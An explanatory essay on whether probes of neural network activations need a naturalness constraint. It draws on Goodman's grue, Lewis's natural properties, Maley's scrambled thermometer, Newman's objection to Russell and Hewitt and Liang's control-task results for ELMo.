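# Do probes of neural networks need a naturalness constraint?

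## What a probe shows, and why its freedom is a problem

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that input, called the layer's activation. Anyone running the network can read these numbers, but they come without labels. To find out whether some of them relate to grammar, for example, researchers usually train a probe, which is a second, much smaller model that predicts a chosen property of the input from the activation alone. When a probe predicts well, people tend to conclude that the network represents the property.

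Probes are a kind of decoder, a function that takes a network's activations and returns an interpretation of them. If a decoder can be any function, it can find almost anything in almost any network. A closely related problem arises in the philosophy of induction. One proposed remedy is a naturalness constraint, a rule that admits only interpretations built from natural properties or relations, on some stated account of "natural". Whether work on neural networks needs such a rule depends on how much probes and the usual follow-up experiments can establish without one.

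### How a probe works

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes probing by dividing the network in two at the layer of interest. The earlier part maps an input s to an activation h(s), a list of d numbers, and the later part maps h(s) to the output. The probe also takes h(s), but it predicts a property Z, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. To train the probe, researchers run inputs with known values of Z through the network, record the activations, and adjust the probe until its predictions match the known values as closely as possible. They then test it on held-out inputs, and it succeeds if its average error on those inputs falls below some threshold.

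The error measure is normally cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gave the right label a low probability. It has a convenient link to information theory. The information that activations carry about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

that is, the uncertainty about Z at the start minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy can never be lower than that remaining uncertainty. So a low error guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information about Z. A high error guarantees nothing, since a better probe might exist.

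Probes differ in the range of patterns they can pick out. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and applies a threshold or a fixed squashing function. If each activation is a point in a space of d dimensions, a linear probe with two possible outputs divides the points with one flat boundary. A non-linear probe, often a small neural network itself, can bend this boundary, so it can pick out far more patterns.

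Many researchers prefer linear probes because of the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) informally describes this as the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in a space of activations. On this view, moving an activation a little way along the "French" direction makes the text more French, and a weighted sum is the right way to measure how far along that direction an activation lies. Park and colleagues found such directions for a range of concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. They also found that the choice of inner product, the rule for measuring angles and lengths in the space, matters a good deal, so the researcher has to supply part of the geometry. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains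 that looking for concepts in directions became more popular than looking in single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a layer has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Suppose BERT, an older language model from Google, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher proposes that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. This example, from Harding, shows how people use claims about representation to explain what a network did, including its mistakes. Harding takes three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. For activations to represent a property, they must carry information about it, the network must use (or "exploit") that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least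 in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

A successful probe shows only that the first condition is met. Researchers usually test the second with an intervention, in which they overwrite part of the activation while the network is running and observe what happens to the output. If reducing the information about Z, and changing nothing else, makes the output worse, the network was using that information.

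One problem is that nobody knows in what form the later layers take up the property, so nobody knows exactly what to erase. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and counts an intervention only if it makes every successful and plausible stand-in less certain about the property. Which probes are plausible depends on the network. If the later part is linear, the probe should be linear too, and among equally successful probes, researchers should prefer the simpler ones. Harding leaves a full account of which probes qualify as an open problem. The choice of probes can change what a study concludes. In one popular method, iterative null space projection, researchers train a linear probe, delete from the activations whatever that probe relied on, train another on what is left, and repeat until linear probes stop working. A non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property.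 If the later layers can too, the researcher may wrongly report that the network never used it.

The second difficulty is "changing nothing else". For example, BERT might have to fill in the missing verb in "The man with the children ___ at us". If a researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular and BERT stops preferring "waves" to "wave", BERT appears to have been using grammatical number. But the same edit may also have damaged the information about which noun goes with which verb, which could produce the same result. Harding therefore requires that the edit leave the results of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. In practice, a researcher can check only a finite list of other properties and has to choose which ones to include.

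To test for misrepresentation, the researcher does something similar with the edit reversed, changing the activation so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the explanation that it mistook the word for a verb passes the test. If BERT's rating doesn't change, the explanation was wrong, however well the original probe scored.

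Harding calls the three conditions building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. A further condition could therefore be added, and the best-known reason to want one comes from Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked his readers to fix some future date t and define a new word. An object is grue if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if no one observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Every one of them is also grue. The evidence for "all emeralds are green" is therefore, instance by instance, also evidence for "all emeralds are grue", and yet the two generalisations disagree about every emerald that first comes to light after t. (No stone has to change colour for this. The predicate just sorts stones by colour and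 date of discovery together.)

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date and joins two conditions with an "or", since that depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are observed before t and are blue, and to things that are not observed before t and are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if first observed before t, and bleen otherwise". For that speaker, the definition of "green" mentions a date and joins two conditions. The logic of the definitions therefore doesn't make one pair of words basic and the other artificial.

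Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People are entitled to project "green" rather than "grue" because they have used "green" in successful predictions for a very long time and "grue" in none. This rule is at least workable for human inquiry, but it is more awkward for interpreting a network, because the record belongs to human language and a network may have learned distinctions that no human language has a word for.

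### Natural properties

David Lewis looked for the difference in the world, not in the history of words. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) counts any class of things as a property, however gerrymandered the class. So any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or unrelated. Such properties cannot explain why things resemble one another or what they can cause. As Lewis puts it, "too much structure is no better than none". He therefore singles out a small minority as natural. Sharing these properties makes things really resemble one another, and the properties matter to causal powers. Naturalness comes in degrees. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, Lewis would rank being negatively charged far above being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

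Lewis then applied the distinction to interpretation. Suppose an interpreter wants to say what someone's inner states are about, and knows what typically causes each state and what behaviour it leads to. This is close to knowing information and use. Lewis argued that it is not enough, because an interpreter can make one perverse assignment and cancel its effects with another. The subject's behaviour then fits a crazy set of beliefs and desires as well as it fits a sensible one. On his account, a standing preference for natural contents rules out the crazy set. The preference is not absolute, since people can talk about grue, but other things being equal, an interpretation in terms of grue is worse than one in terms of an ordinary colour.

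If that argument carries over to networks, information and use cannot be enough. It is not obvious that it does, because a researcher with a probe normally chooses the property and labels the inputs in advance. This fixes part of the interpretation in a way that Lewis's interpreter cannot count on. Nobody has labels for the intermediate steps of a computation, so a researcher interpreting those steps has more freedom to make mistakes that cancel out.

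### Four words and sixteen properties

A toy network illustrates the difficulty. It receives one of four words and has to output either the verb "runs" or the verb "run". One of its layers produces two numbers.

| Word | First number | Second number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | runs |
| cats | 0 | 1 | run |
| dog | 1 | 0 | runs |
| dogs | 1 | 1 | run |

The later part of the network looks only at the second number: 1 gives "run" and 0 gives "runs".

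Suppose the decoder is a lookup table that assigns a yes or a no to each activation. With four activations, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible tables. Each table picks out a set of words, and on Lewis's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* describes it, there is a property for every set. So there are 16 yes/no properties, and some table decodes each of them with perfect accuracy.

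We learn very little from most of these successes. Two of the tables have the same answer for every word, so they carry no information. Two give grammatical number (one for plural, and one for singular with the answers swapped), which is what the network acts on. Two give species, and they show that the layer distinguishes cats from dogs, although the choice of verb does not depend on this. The other ten show only that the four activations differ from one another. One of these ten is for what we can call the mixed property, which is being singular and feline or plural and canine. It is true of "cat" and "dogs" and false of "cats" and "dog". The mixed property is a simple example of a gruesome predicate, and its table is a gerrymandered decoding. All sixteen tables score 100%, so accuracy cannot rank them.

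Serious researchers don't use lookup tables, which would fail at once on new words, and they have ways to measure how much a probe can memorise. But a species probe could pass a test on new words without showing how the network picks its verb. Requiring probes to be linear doesn't solve the problem either. With the two numbers above, a linear probe can produce fourteen of the sixteen properties, all except the mixed one and its opposite. Adding a third number that is 1 for "dogs" and 0 for the other words lets a linear probe produce all sixteen, and real layers have thousands of numbers.

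Interventions do much better. Overwriting the second number switches the verb, and overwriting the first does nothing. A researcher can change the mixed property for "cat" by overwriting either number. If they keep species fixed and overwrite the second, the verb switches, and the mixed property appears to be in use. If they keep grammatical number fixed and overwrite the first, nothing happens. They can't change the mixed property while keeping both fixed, because any two of the three properties determine the third. For example, "plural" is just "mixed if canine, not mixed if feline". This is Goodman's symmetry again, but trying all the edits breaks it. Every edit that changes grammatical number switches the verb, and no edit that preserves it does, while some edits change the mixed property without switching the verb. This distinguishes the two properties without anyone having to decide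 which is natural.

That is a good result for information and use, but it covers only four words. The property "plural if the word is one of these four, and singular otherwise" agrees with "plural" on every label in the table and after every edit. Testing "horses" would separate the two, but another equally contrived property can agree with "plural" on "horses" and differ on the next word. Interventions supply more and better evidence, but they do not by themselves determine how to project it to untried inputs, which was Goodman's original problem.

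Most people working on the question would limit which functions can serve as decoders, but they disagree about where the limits should come from. Harding bases them on what the network's later layers could plausibly compute. Corey Maley, a philosopher who works on analog computation, requires that analog representations rest on natural relations. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single natural decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and control. A decoder may recover a property from a network's activations, and interventions may show that the network's later computation depends on that property. The question is whether such information and use are enough to say that the network represents the property, or whether the decoding must also be natural.

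## A thermometer with scrambled heights

In an ordinary liquid thermometer, the column gets taller as the air gets warmer. Maley (2026), in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, scrambles the heights to show why he requires analog representations to rest on natural relations.

Suppose the thermometer covers temperatures from 0 °C to 100 °C, and the liquid can stand at any whole number of centimetres from 0 to 100. In a normal thermometer, 0 °C would correspond to 0 cm, 1 °C to 1 cm, and so on. In the scrambled one, 0 °C corresponds to 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm, 2 °C to 5 cm, and so on with no pattern. If each whole degree has its own height, anyone with a full chart of which height goes with which temperature can still read the temperature to the nearest degree, so the heights carry as much information about temperature as before.

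Philosophers often say that thermometers, maps and photographs work by a homomorphism, a mapping that takes related items in one set to related items in another. The scrambled chart doesn't preserve the usual order of heights, since it pairs 1 °C with 44 cm and 2 °C with 5 cm. But Maley defines a new order among the heights, in which 12 cm comes before 44 cm, 44 cm comes before 5 cm, and so on down the chart. Whenever one temperature is lower than another, its height comes before the other's in this new order, so the chart is a homomorphism.

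This works for any chart. There are about 9.4 × 10¹⁵⁹ ways to pair 101 temperatures with 101 heights, and for each one we can define a relation among the heights that makes the pairing a homomorphism. Only one pairing preserves the ordinary order from shorter to taller, or two if a taller column may also mean colder air.

### Order among magnitudes

Maley's remedy is to require a natural relation between temperature and height. He concedes that "natural" is a vexed term and uses it narrowly, to mean that the relation preserves the order among magnitudes, which are quantities whose values can be greater or less. Temperature and height are both magnitudes, so a taller column must always mean a higher temperature. The invented relation fails because it ignores which heights are taller. In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley says that magnitudes come with this order "for free", so nobody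 has to stipulate it.

A digital thermometer does not meet the condition. When the temperature rises from 73 to 74 degrees, the display changes from "73" to "74", but the new pattern of digits is not taller or greater in any other way that matters. A photograph meets the condition in more than one dimension. The grey level at each point follows the amount of light in the scene, and points further left in the photograph stand for points further left in the scene. Maley argues that "structural representation", philosophers' usual name for maps and map-like brain states, is just another name for analog representation.

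He asks for a homomorphism rather than the stricter isomorphism, in which every item on each side has exactly one partner on the other. Temperature presumably varies smoothly while the liquid moves in steps of a centimetre, so many temperatures share each height. Maley (2023), in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*, makes the same point with watches. A ticking second hand has 60 positions a minute and a millisecond stopwatch has 60,000, but both represent time, only at different resolutions. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, had defined these notions with a form of isomorphism and now agrees that this was too strict. Mallory's mapping runs from the representations to the things they represent, as a decoder does, so a homomorphism allows several activations to stand for the same thing.

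Scrambling a thermometer's heights makes it harder to use. To tell which of two rooms is warmer, the owner has to look up both heights instead of comparing them at a glance. Small errors can also become large ones. If the liquid stands a centimetre too high, a normal thermometer is off by one degree, but a scrambled one could be off by ninety. Averaging the heights no longer gives the height for the average temperature. The average of 0 °C and 2 °C is 1 °C, but their scrambled heights, 12 cm and 5 cm, average 8.5 cm, and the height for 1 °C is 44 cm.

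For the averages to come out right, the heights must be evenly spaced as well as in the right order. If the heights for 0 °C, 1 °C and 2 °C were 0 cm, 1 cm and 10 cm, they would be in order, but the average would still be wrong. Spacing matters for neural networks because most of what a layer computes is weighted sums, which depend on how far apart two numbers are as well as on which is greater.

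Maley allows that the scrambled thermometer may still be a representation of some other type, perhaps a symbolic one. His constraint therefore stops scrambled decodings from counting as analog, but doesn't forbid them. A researcher with a badly gerrymandered decoding of a network could accept the constraint and say that the network uses a symbolic code.

### Newman's objection to Russell

Philosophers first met the problem of invented relations in a debate about perception. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that all we can know of the external world is its structure, meaning the pattern of relations among things, not what the things or the relations are like in themselves. A year later, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman objected that this leaves almost nothing to know. In a passage that Isaac (2019) quotes in *The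 Allegory of Isomorphism*, Newman wrote that "any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure W", as long as there are the right number of them.

Three things are enough for a proof. Let W be the structure of three points in a row, with a before b, b before c, and a before c. Now take any three objects, say a cat, the Moon and a spoon. Pair a with the cat, b with the Moon and c with the spoon, and let R be the following list of ordered pairs and nothing more:

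R = {(cat, Moon), (Moon, spoon), (cat, spoon)}

There are nine ordered pairs of points. In three of them the first point comes before the second, and in exactly those three the first point's partner stands in R to the second point's partner. So the cat, the Moon and the spoon have the structure W. The proof relied only on there being three of them. There are 512 possible relations on three points, because each of the nine pairs is either in the relation or not. The same method would work for any of them, because we can always take the pairs in the relation and replace each point with its partner. It would also work for larger sets.

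Ketland (2013) states the general result in *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma*. Suppose a model represents the world whenever some relations in the world have the same structure as the model. Then a model represents the world if and only if the world contains at least as many things as the model does. Ketland credits Roy Cook with the remark that physics would then amount to counting.

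Maley's invented relation is an R of this kind. He used the chart to copy the order of the temperatures onto the heights.

### Replies to Newman

The proof assumes that any list of ordered pairs counts as a relation, and several of the replies reject this. On Isaac's reading, Russell accepted the force of the objection in an April 1928 letter to Newman, and offered "co-punctuality" as a relation that we can perceive and so know in more than its structure. There is some doubt about what Russell meant, because Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter is missing a crucial "not". Also in 1928, Rudolf Carnap answered a similar worry with what he called founded relations, which are natural relations that people can experience and that, as Isaac explains, are the same in the world as in experience.

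Lewis gave a reply of this sort in 1984 to Hilary Putnam, who had argued on similar grounds that a theory cannot pick out the things it is meant to be about, because too many other things would make it true. According to Isaac, Lewis accepted the formal reasoning but held that only natural relations are eligible when we ask what a theory is about.

Ketland (2013), in *Structural Representation Again*, turns this into a definition, starting from the idea that a model represents the world relative to certain relations. A model "r-represents" the world if it represents it relative to some relations or other, and Newman's objection then applies. A model "Lewis-represents" the world if it represents it relative to some natural relations or other. Natural relations are far fewer, and they exclude gerrymandered cases such as being an electron or a cheese sandwich. Ketland claims only that, at first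 sight, the second definition avoids the objection.

A naturalness constraint may not rule out trivial matches if the structure is simple. The cat, the Moon and the spoon all have different masses, and mass is a real physical magnitude. If we pair a with the spoon, b with the cat and c with the Moon, then "is lighter than" gives them the structure W without any invented relation. The same goes for any three objects with different masses. So a simple order is still very easy to find if we can choose both the natural relation and the pairing. The thermometer is less open to this problem because its construction determines which height goes with which temperature.

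Ketland also accepts that we can avoid the objection without a theory of naturalness, by fixing the relations through an independent convention or description before asking whether the model fits. Isaac develops a similar idea and argues that the objection rests on a confusion. A claim that two things share a structure only makes sense once we have said which relations we mean. For example, the whole numbers and the fractions differ in their usual order, since there is always another fraction between two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. Someone could invent a new order for the fractions that matches the usual order of the whole numbers, but that would not show that the usual orders match.

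Isaac adds that there should be a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They knew that the wiring from the eye connected these cells to the visual scene, but not which features of the scene made them fire. Spots of light and dark didn't work. Then someone accidentally pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of vision, and a cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel had to find a feature among the things that reached the cells, and could not invent one to suit the firing. In Isaac's view, constraints like these pick out the relations that count, and the relations don't need any special metaphysical status.

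A well-run probing study fixes its property in advance, as Isaac asks. Doing so is less reassuring if the researcher tries a very wide range of decoders and reports the one that works. Nor does choosing a property in advance make it a sensible one. In the toy network with four words, a researcher could have announced the mixed property (singular and feline, or plural and canine) before looking at any activations, and a lookup table would still have decoded it perfectly. Isaac's demand for a mechanism helps more, because the researcher then has to explain how the network came to match the property.

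### Whether anything uses the order

Maley acknowledges that we can use his condition to classify something we already know to be a representation, but not to find out whether it is one. The temperature of a statue of Nikola Tesla in his office probably rises and falls with that of the surrounding air. This is an orderly mapping between two magnitudes, but the statue is not a thermometer. Maley notes that homomorphisms of this type are still relatively easy to find. For brains and large language models, he says, we need independent reasons to think that something is a representation. These come from how it responds to what it might represent, which mechanisms produce the response, and what effects it has downstream.

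The visual cortex shows why such reasons matter. In V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places in the visual field. Distances between cells roughly match distances in the scene, so Maley counts this as an analog representation. Artiga (2023), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, points out that the layout may just save energy. Cells that respond to nearby places tend to develop strong connections, which use a lot of energy, and keeping those cells close together reduces the amount. If that is the only reason for the layout, moving some cells while keeping their inputs and outputs the same would not affect how well V1 does its job. Nothing in the brain would be using the map in V1 as a map. Maley accepts that the existence of the mapping does not settle the matter.

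To judge whether a system exploits a correspondence of this kind, Artiga asks whether it would do its job less well if the match between the two relations were weakened and everything else stayed the same. For example, some crickets have cells that detect the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell normally fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and an injection raises this to 100 times. The cricket escapes as often as before, as long as "on" still goes with ultrasound and "off" with its absence. So it uses the two states and not the relation between them. Artiga thinks the same may be true of a light-sensitive cell with many firing rates. We could explain how the cell does its job by listing each rate with the light level that causes it and the effects it has, without mentioning that one rate is higher than another.

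By this test, whether the order of a thermometer's heights matters depends on how they are used. If a computer switches off a heater at 20 °C by looking up the liquid's height in the full chart, it works equally well with normal and scrambled heights. The order does matter if the heater switches off when the rising liquid touches an electrical contact 20 cm up the tube. With the scrambled heights, the liquid would stand at 44 cm when the room is at 1 °C, so the heater would switch off even though the room is close to freezing.

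The philosopher Nicholas Shea asks for more than this. In a passage Artiga quotes, he writes that "relations between putative representations should make a difference to downstream computations or behavior". Some component has to respond to the relation itself. A fan that runs whenever the column in the kitchen is taller than the one in the hall would qualify, because it compares two heights. Artiga's example from neuroscience is a hypothesis about how the brain tracks which properties belong to the same object. On this hypothesis, if the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in sync, other cells detect this, and the brain treats the yellow thing and the round thing as one object.

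Mallory applies this condition to language models. Most are transformers, which have components called attention heads that determine how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. A head takes a list of numbers for each of two words, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The total, called a dot product, depends on how the two lists are related. Mallory therefore thinks that attention heads make the relations between activations available for use, and that structural representation can occur there. Mallory finds no such operation, and so no structural representation, in a recurrent network, an older design that compresses everything it has read so far into one list of numbers.

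Mallory and Maley disagree about how to classify an orderly set of states when no operation compares them. Mallory would call it analogue but not structural. Maley uses the two terms to mean the same thing and treats the operations as a separate matter. He compares an anemometer, which counts rotations to measure the wind, with a bombsight that feeds a setting for wind speed into several thousand moving parts. Both represent wind speed in an analogue way, although the bombsight does far more with it. Mallory and Maley disagree mainly about where a representation ends and the computations that act on it begin. They agree that we can't tell from an orderly mapping alone what a network does with it.

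Order among representations can also be useful when the relation between them represents nothing. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, discusses neurons whose firing rate stands for a number of items, with similar rates for similar numbers. Shea calls such a family of representations organized. This organization makes it easier to build a process that adds two numbers, because the process can work in a regular way over the whole range. It is not structural representation by Shea's standard, but a scrambled code would still make the addition much harder.

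Artiga says that people who call neural networks homomorphic to their targets still have to show that the networks use the matching relations. Scrambling is an awkward way to test this in a neural network. If a researcher scrambles the numbers in an activation and unscrambles them just before the next layer, the output cannot change, so the test would never show that a network uses any relation. If the researcher doesn't unscramble them, almost any scrambling will ruin the output, whether or not the original order matched anything in the world. It would be more informative to raise or lower one quantity a little and check whether the output changes as it would for a slightly warmer or colder day.

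### Which magnitudes count in a network

Many properties that researchers probe for have no order to preserve. Nouns, for example, are not greater or less than verbs. Maley discusses a similar case with a conveyor belt at a supermarket checkout. One sensor measures the distance to the nearest item and switches on a light when the item is close enough. This is a very coarse analog representation, because the designer could add more levels of brightness for more distances. Another sensor switches on its light when an item breaks a beam. An item cannot break the beam a little more or a little less in the relevant sense, so Maley does not count this as analog at any resolution. His constraint therefore rules nothing out in a large share of probing studies.

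A further problem arises when the property does have an order, as temperatures and dates do. The problem is easiest to see using Lewis's earlier account of analog representation, on which Maley built his own. Lewis's *Analog and Digital* (1971) replied to Goodman's claim that in analog representation there is always another possible value between any two. Lewis gave the example of a computer that takes in the number 137 as a resistance of 137 ohms. He counted it as an analog computer even if the resistance comes from a switch that adds fixed one-ohm resistors, so that no value between whole ohms is possible.

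A common alternative is that analog representation is representation by physical magnitudes. Lewis showed that this is too broad. Take the voltages between 36 pairs of wires in a computer. Write 1 for each positive voltage and 0 for each negative one, and read the result as a binary number:

V = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2³⁵b₃₅

Here b₀ is the digit for the first voltage, b₁ the digit for the second, and so on. This is a clear case of digital representation. But the definition of V uses only voltages and arithmetic, so V is also a physical magnitude, and its values are ordered. When V goes from 3 to 4, the digits change from 011 to 100. Three voltages change sign, and none of them increases by one unit.

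Lewis therefore requires the magnitude to be primitive or almost primitive in physics. Resistance qualifies, as do simple variations on it such as resistance rounded to the nearest ohm, but V does not. However, physics has no fixed list of primitive terms, and someone could always restate it with V as one of them. Lewis answers that the restatement must be good by our usual standards of "economy, elegance, convenience, familiarity". The difficulty is much the same as with "grue", and familiarity is close to Goodman's own solution, entrenchment. Lewis's later theory of natural properties doesn't obviously help. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physical Magnitudes* observes, the theory seems to treat a mass of 5 kg and a mass of 7 kg as two distinct natural properties, while physics uses magnitudes such as mass.

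We can define the scrambled thermometer's "chart reading" as the number of degrees next to the liquid's height on the scrambled chart. It is 0 when the liquid stands at 12 cm, 1 at 44 cm and 2 at 5 cm. The chart reading goes up whenever the temperature does. If it counts as a magnitude, then the scrambled thermometer satisfies Maley's condition after all. We can also calculate it without a lookup table, because a quadratic formula gives the right reading for these three heights, and a longer polynomial gives it for all 101.

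The same applies to a decoder that outputs a number. Its outputs are ordered by "less than", however strange the calculation that produces them. If they rise with the property being predicted, they preserve its order. So the order condition excludes very few of the decoders that predict such a property well. This is an inference from Maley's definition, not his own claim. He could reply that a chart reading is not a magnitude of the liquid as its height is, which seems right. But then the constraint depends mostly on an account of which magnitudes are natural, and only slightly on the order of their values.

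It isn't clear what that account would be for a network. The separate numbers in an activation might be the primitive magnitudes, and Lewis allowed only simple functions of one or a few of those. But if the linear representation hypothesis is correct, the important quantities are positions along directions, and each position is a weighted sum of perhaps thousands of numbers. One could answer that weighted sums are basic in a network because each layer computes them from its inputs. That is reasonable, but it relies on what the network computes and not on physics.

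The hardware makes it even harder to rely on physics. Most networks run on digital chips, which store each number in an activation as a pattern of bits. In the standard 32-bit format, the pattern for 1.0 contains seven ones and the pattern for 2.0 contains a single one. The pattern for 2.0 is not physically greater than the pattern for 1.0, just as "74" on a display is not taller than "73". If an analog representation needs a primitive physical magnitude, then the numbers in an ordinary language model's activations are not analog representations of anything. This too is an inference from Lewis's definition and Maley's remarks about digital displays. It would have the odd consequence that running the same network on a chip that uses voltages instead of bit patterns could make its activations analog, even if the outputs and the results of every probe stayed practically the same.

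Some accounts put less weight on the hardware. Mallory treats directions as representations in a language model and describes them as a geometric abstraction over the stored values. Lee, Myers and Rabin (2023), in *The Structure of Analog Representation*, argue that a system is analog because of the way its interpretation maps structure in the representations to structure in what they represent. On either view, one can say that 2.0 is greater than 1.0 in a network without claiming that anything in the chip is physically greater. This order is more than a label because it comes from the chip's circuits for addition and comparison, which treat the pattern for 2.0 as greater than the pattern for 1.0. To show that the order of the stored numbers also represents an order in the world, such as the order of temperatures, a researcher would still have to show that the later layers rely on the match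 between the two orders.

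## Probes trained on random word labels

Maley's condition doesn't restrict probes for unordered properties such as parts of speech. Computational linguists studying these properties had already tried to measure the problem of over-flexible decoders. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict labels they had assigned to words at random. If a probe does well even on these labels, its success with real grammar is weaker evidence about the network.

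### Made-up parts of speech

Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a 2018 language model. Its layer 0 processes each word in isolation, and its two further layers also use the rest of the sentence. They took their text from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word is labeled with one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

The control task assigns a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. "Cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb, and "quickly" as a plural noun. No network can have picked up these labels from ordinary text. A probe can learn them only by identifying which word an activation came from and memorising that word's tag. Because a word's tag never changes, memorised tags also work in test sentences, except for words that did not appear in the training data.

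Hewitt and Liang then define a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

These are their results for ELMo's layer 1. A hidden unit is one of the intermediate numbers that a non-linear probe computes.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
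| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags but differ by nearly 29 points on the random tags. The probe with 1,000 hidden units, a popular design at the time, does almost as well on the random tags as on the real ones. Cutting it to 10 units lowers its accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point and more than triples its selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

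The number of weights in a probe is a poor guide to how much it can memorise. The two squeezed probes have almost the same number of weights, about 10,700, but the non-linear one gets 80.6% of the random tags right and the linear one gets 64.0%. The ordinary linear probe has over four times as many weights as either, but its accuracy is between theirs.

Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare probes to "craftspeople", whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had. A companion blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, illustrates the point with a camera. If we train a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

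A random tag is close to a gruesome predicate. The words with a given tag might be "cat", "quickly", "seventeen" and a few hundred others with nothing in common, so a definition of the tag would be a very long list joined by "or". A probe that has learned the tags is a gerrymandered decoding, and its control accuracy measures how well a probe can learn such decodings. However, "grue" also yields predictions about emeralds that nobody has seen yet, whereas the list gives no basis for predicting the tag of a new word, so a probe can only guess it. The control task therefore tests for arbitrary rules that don't generalise to new words, unlike the rule in Goodman's puzzle, which extends to new cases.

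### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Even linear probes can memorise, and simple algebra shows how much. For an activation x of d numbers, a linear probe's weighted sum is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

and a positive score means "yes". With d weights and the constant b, known as the bias term, there are d + 1 numbers to adjust. Now take n activations and label them in any way at all. To fit the labels, it is enough to make the score +1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no". That gives n equations with d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), the equations always have a solution. The probe can then fit every possible labelling, however gruesome.

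This is why the toy network needed a third number before a linear probe could fit every labelling of its four words. There is also an exact formula for the number of labellings that a linear probe can fit when the points are in general position:

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For four words and two numbers, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, as before.

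ELMo's activations contain 1,024 numbers each, so a linear probe can fit any yes/no labelling of 1,025 activations. For Meta's more recent LLaMA 3.1 8B, whose activations contain 4,096 numbers, the limit is 4,097. A researcher who trains a linear probe on 2,000 sentences from that model should therefore expect a perfect fit to the training data, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Real activations often lie close to a smaller space, so the fit may need very large weights, which researchers often penalise. Perfect training accuracy doesn't show that the probe has found a real pattern. Held-out sentences can test this, because a probe that has memorised coin tosses scores about 50% on new ones.

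The share of labellings that a linear probe can fit falls quickly as examples are added. With activations of 1,024 numbers, a linear probe can fit exactly half of all possible labellings of 2,050 examples, but fewer than one in a quadrillion for 2,500 examples. The Penn Treebank has 950,028 words of training text, so no linear probe could fit a separate random tag for every occurrence. Hewitt and Liang's task is easier because all occurrences of a word such as "cat" share a tag and probably have similar activations. The probe mostly has to fit distinct words, and a fairly small number of common words makes up much of any English text. This may be how a linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right.

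### The argument for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) disagree that a probe's power is a fault. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. If a probe is meant to estimate how much information an activation carries, weakening it only makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds grammar in an activation and one that learns the task for itself.

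They then show that the total amount of information is not very interesting. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing can never add information about a property T. For any function c applied to an activation R,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)).

BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't carry more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. BERT also almost certainly gives every word in every sentence a different activation, so someone could in principle recover the sentence from the activations. We therefore know before training any probe that the activations carry as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about BERT.

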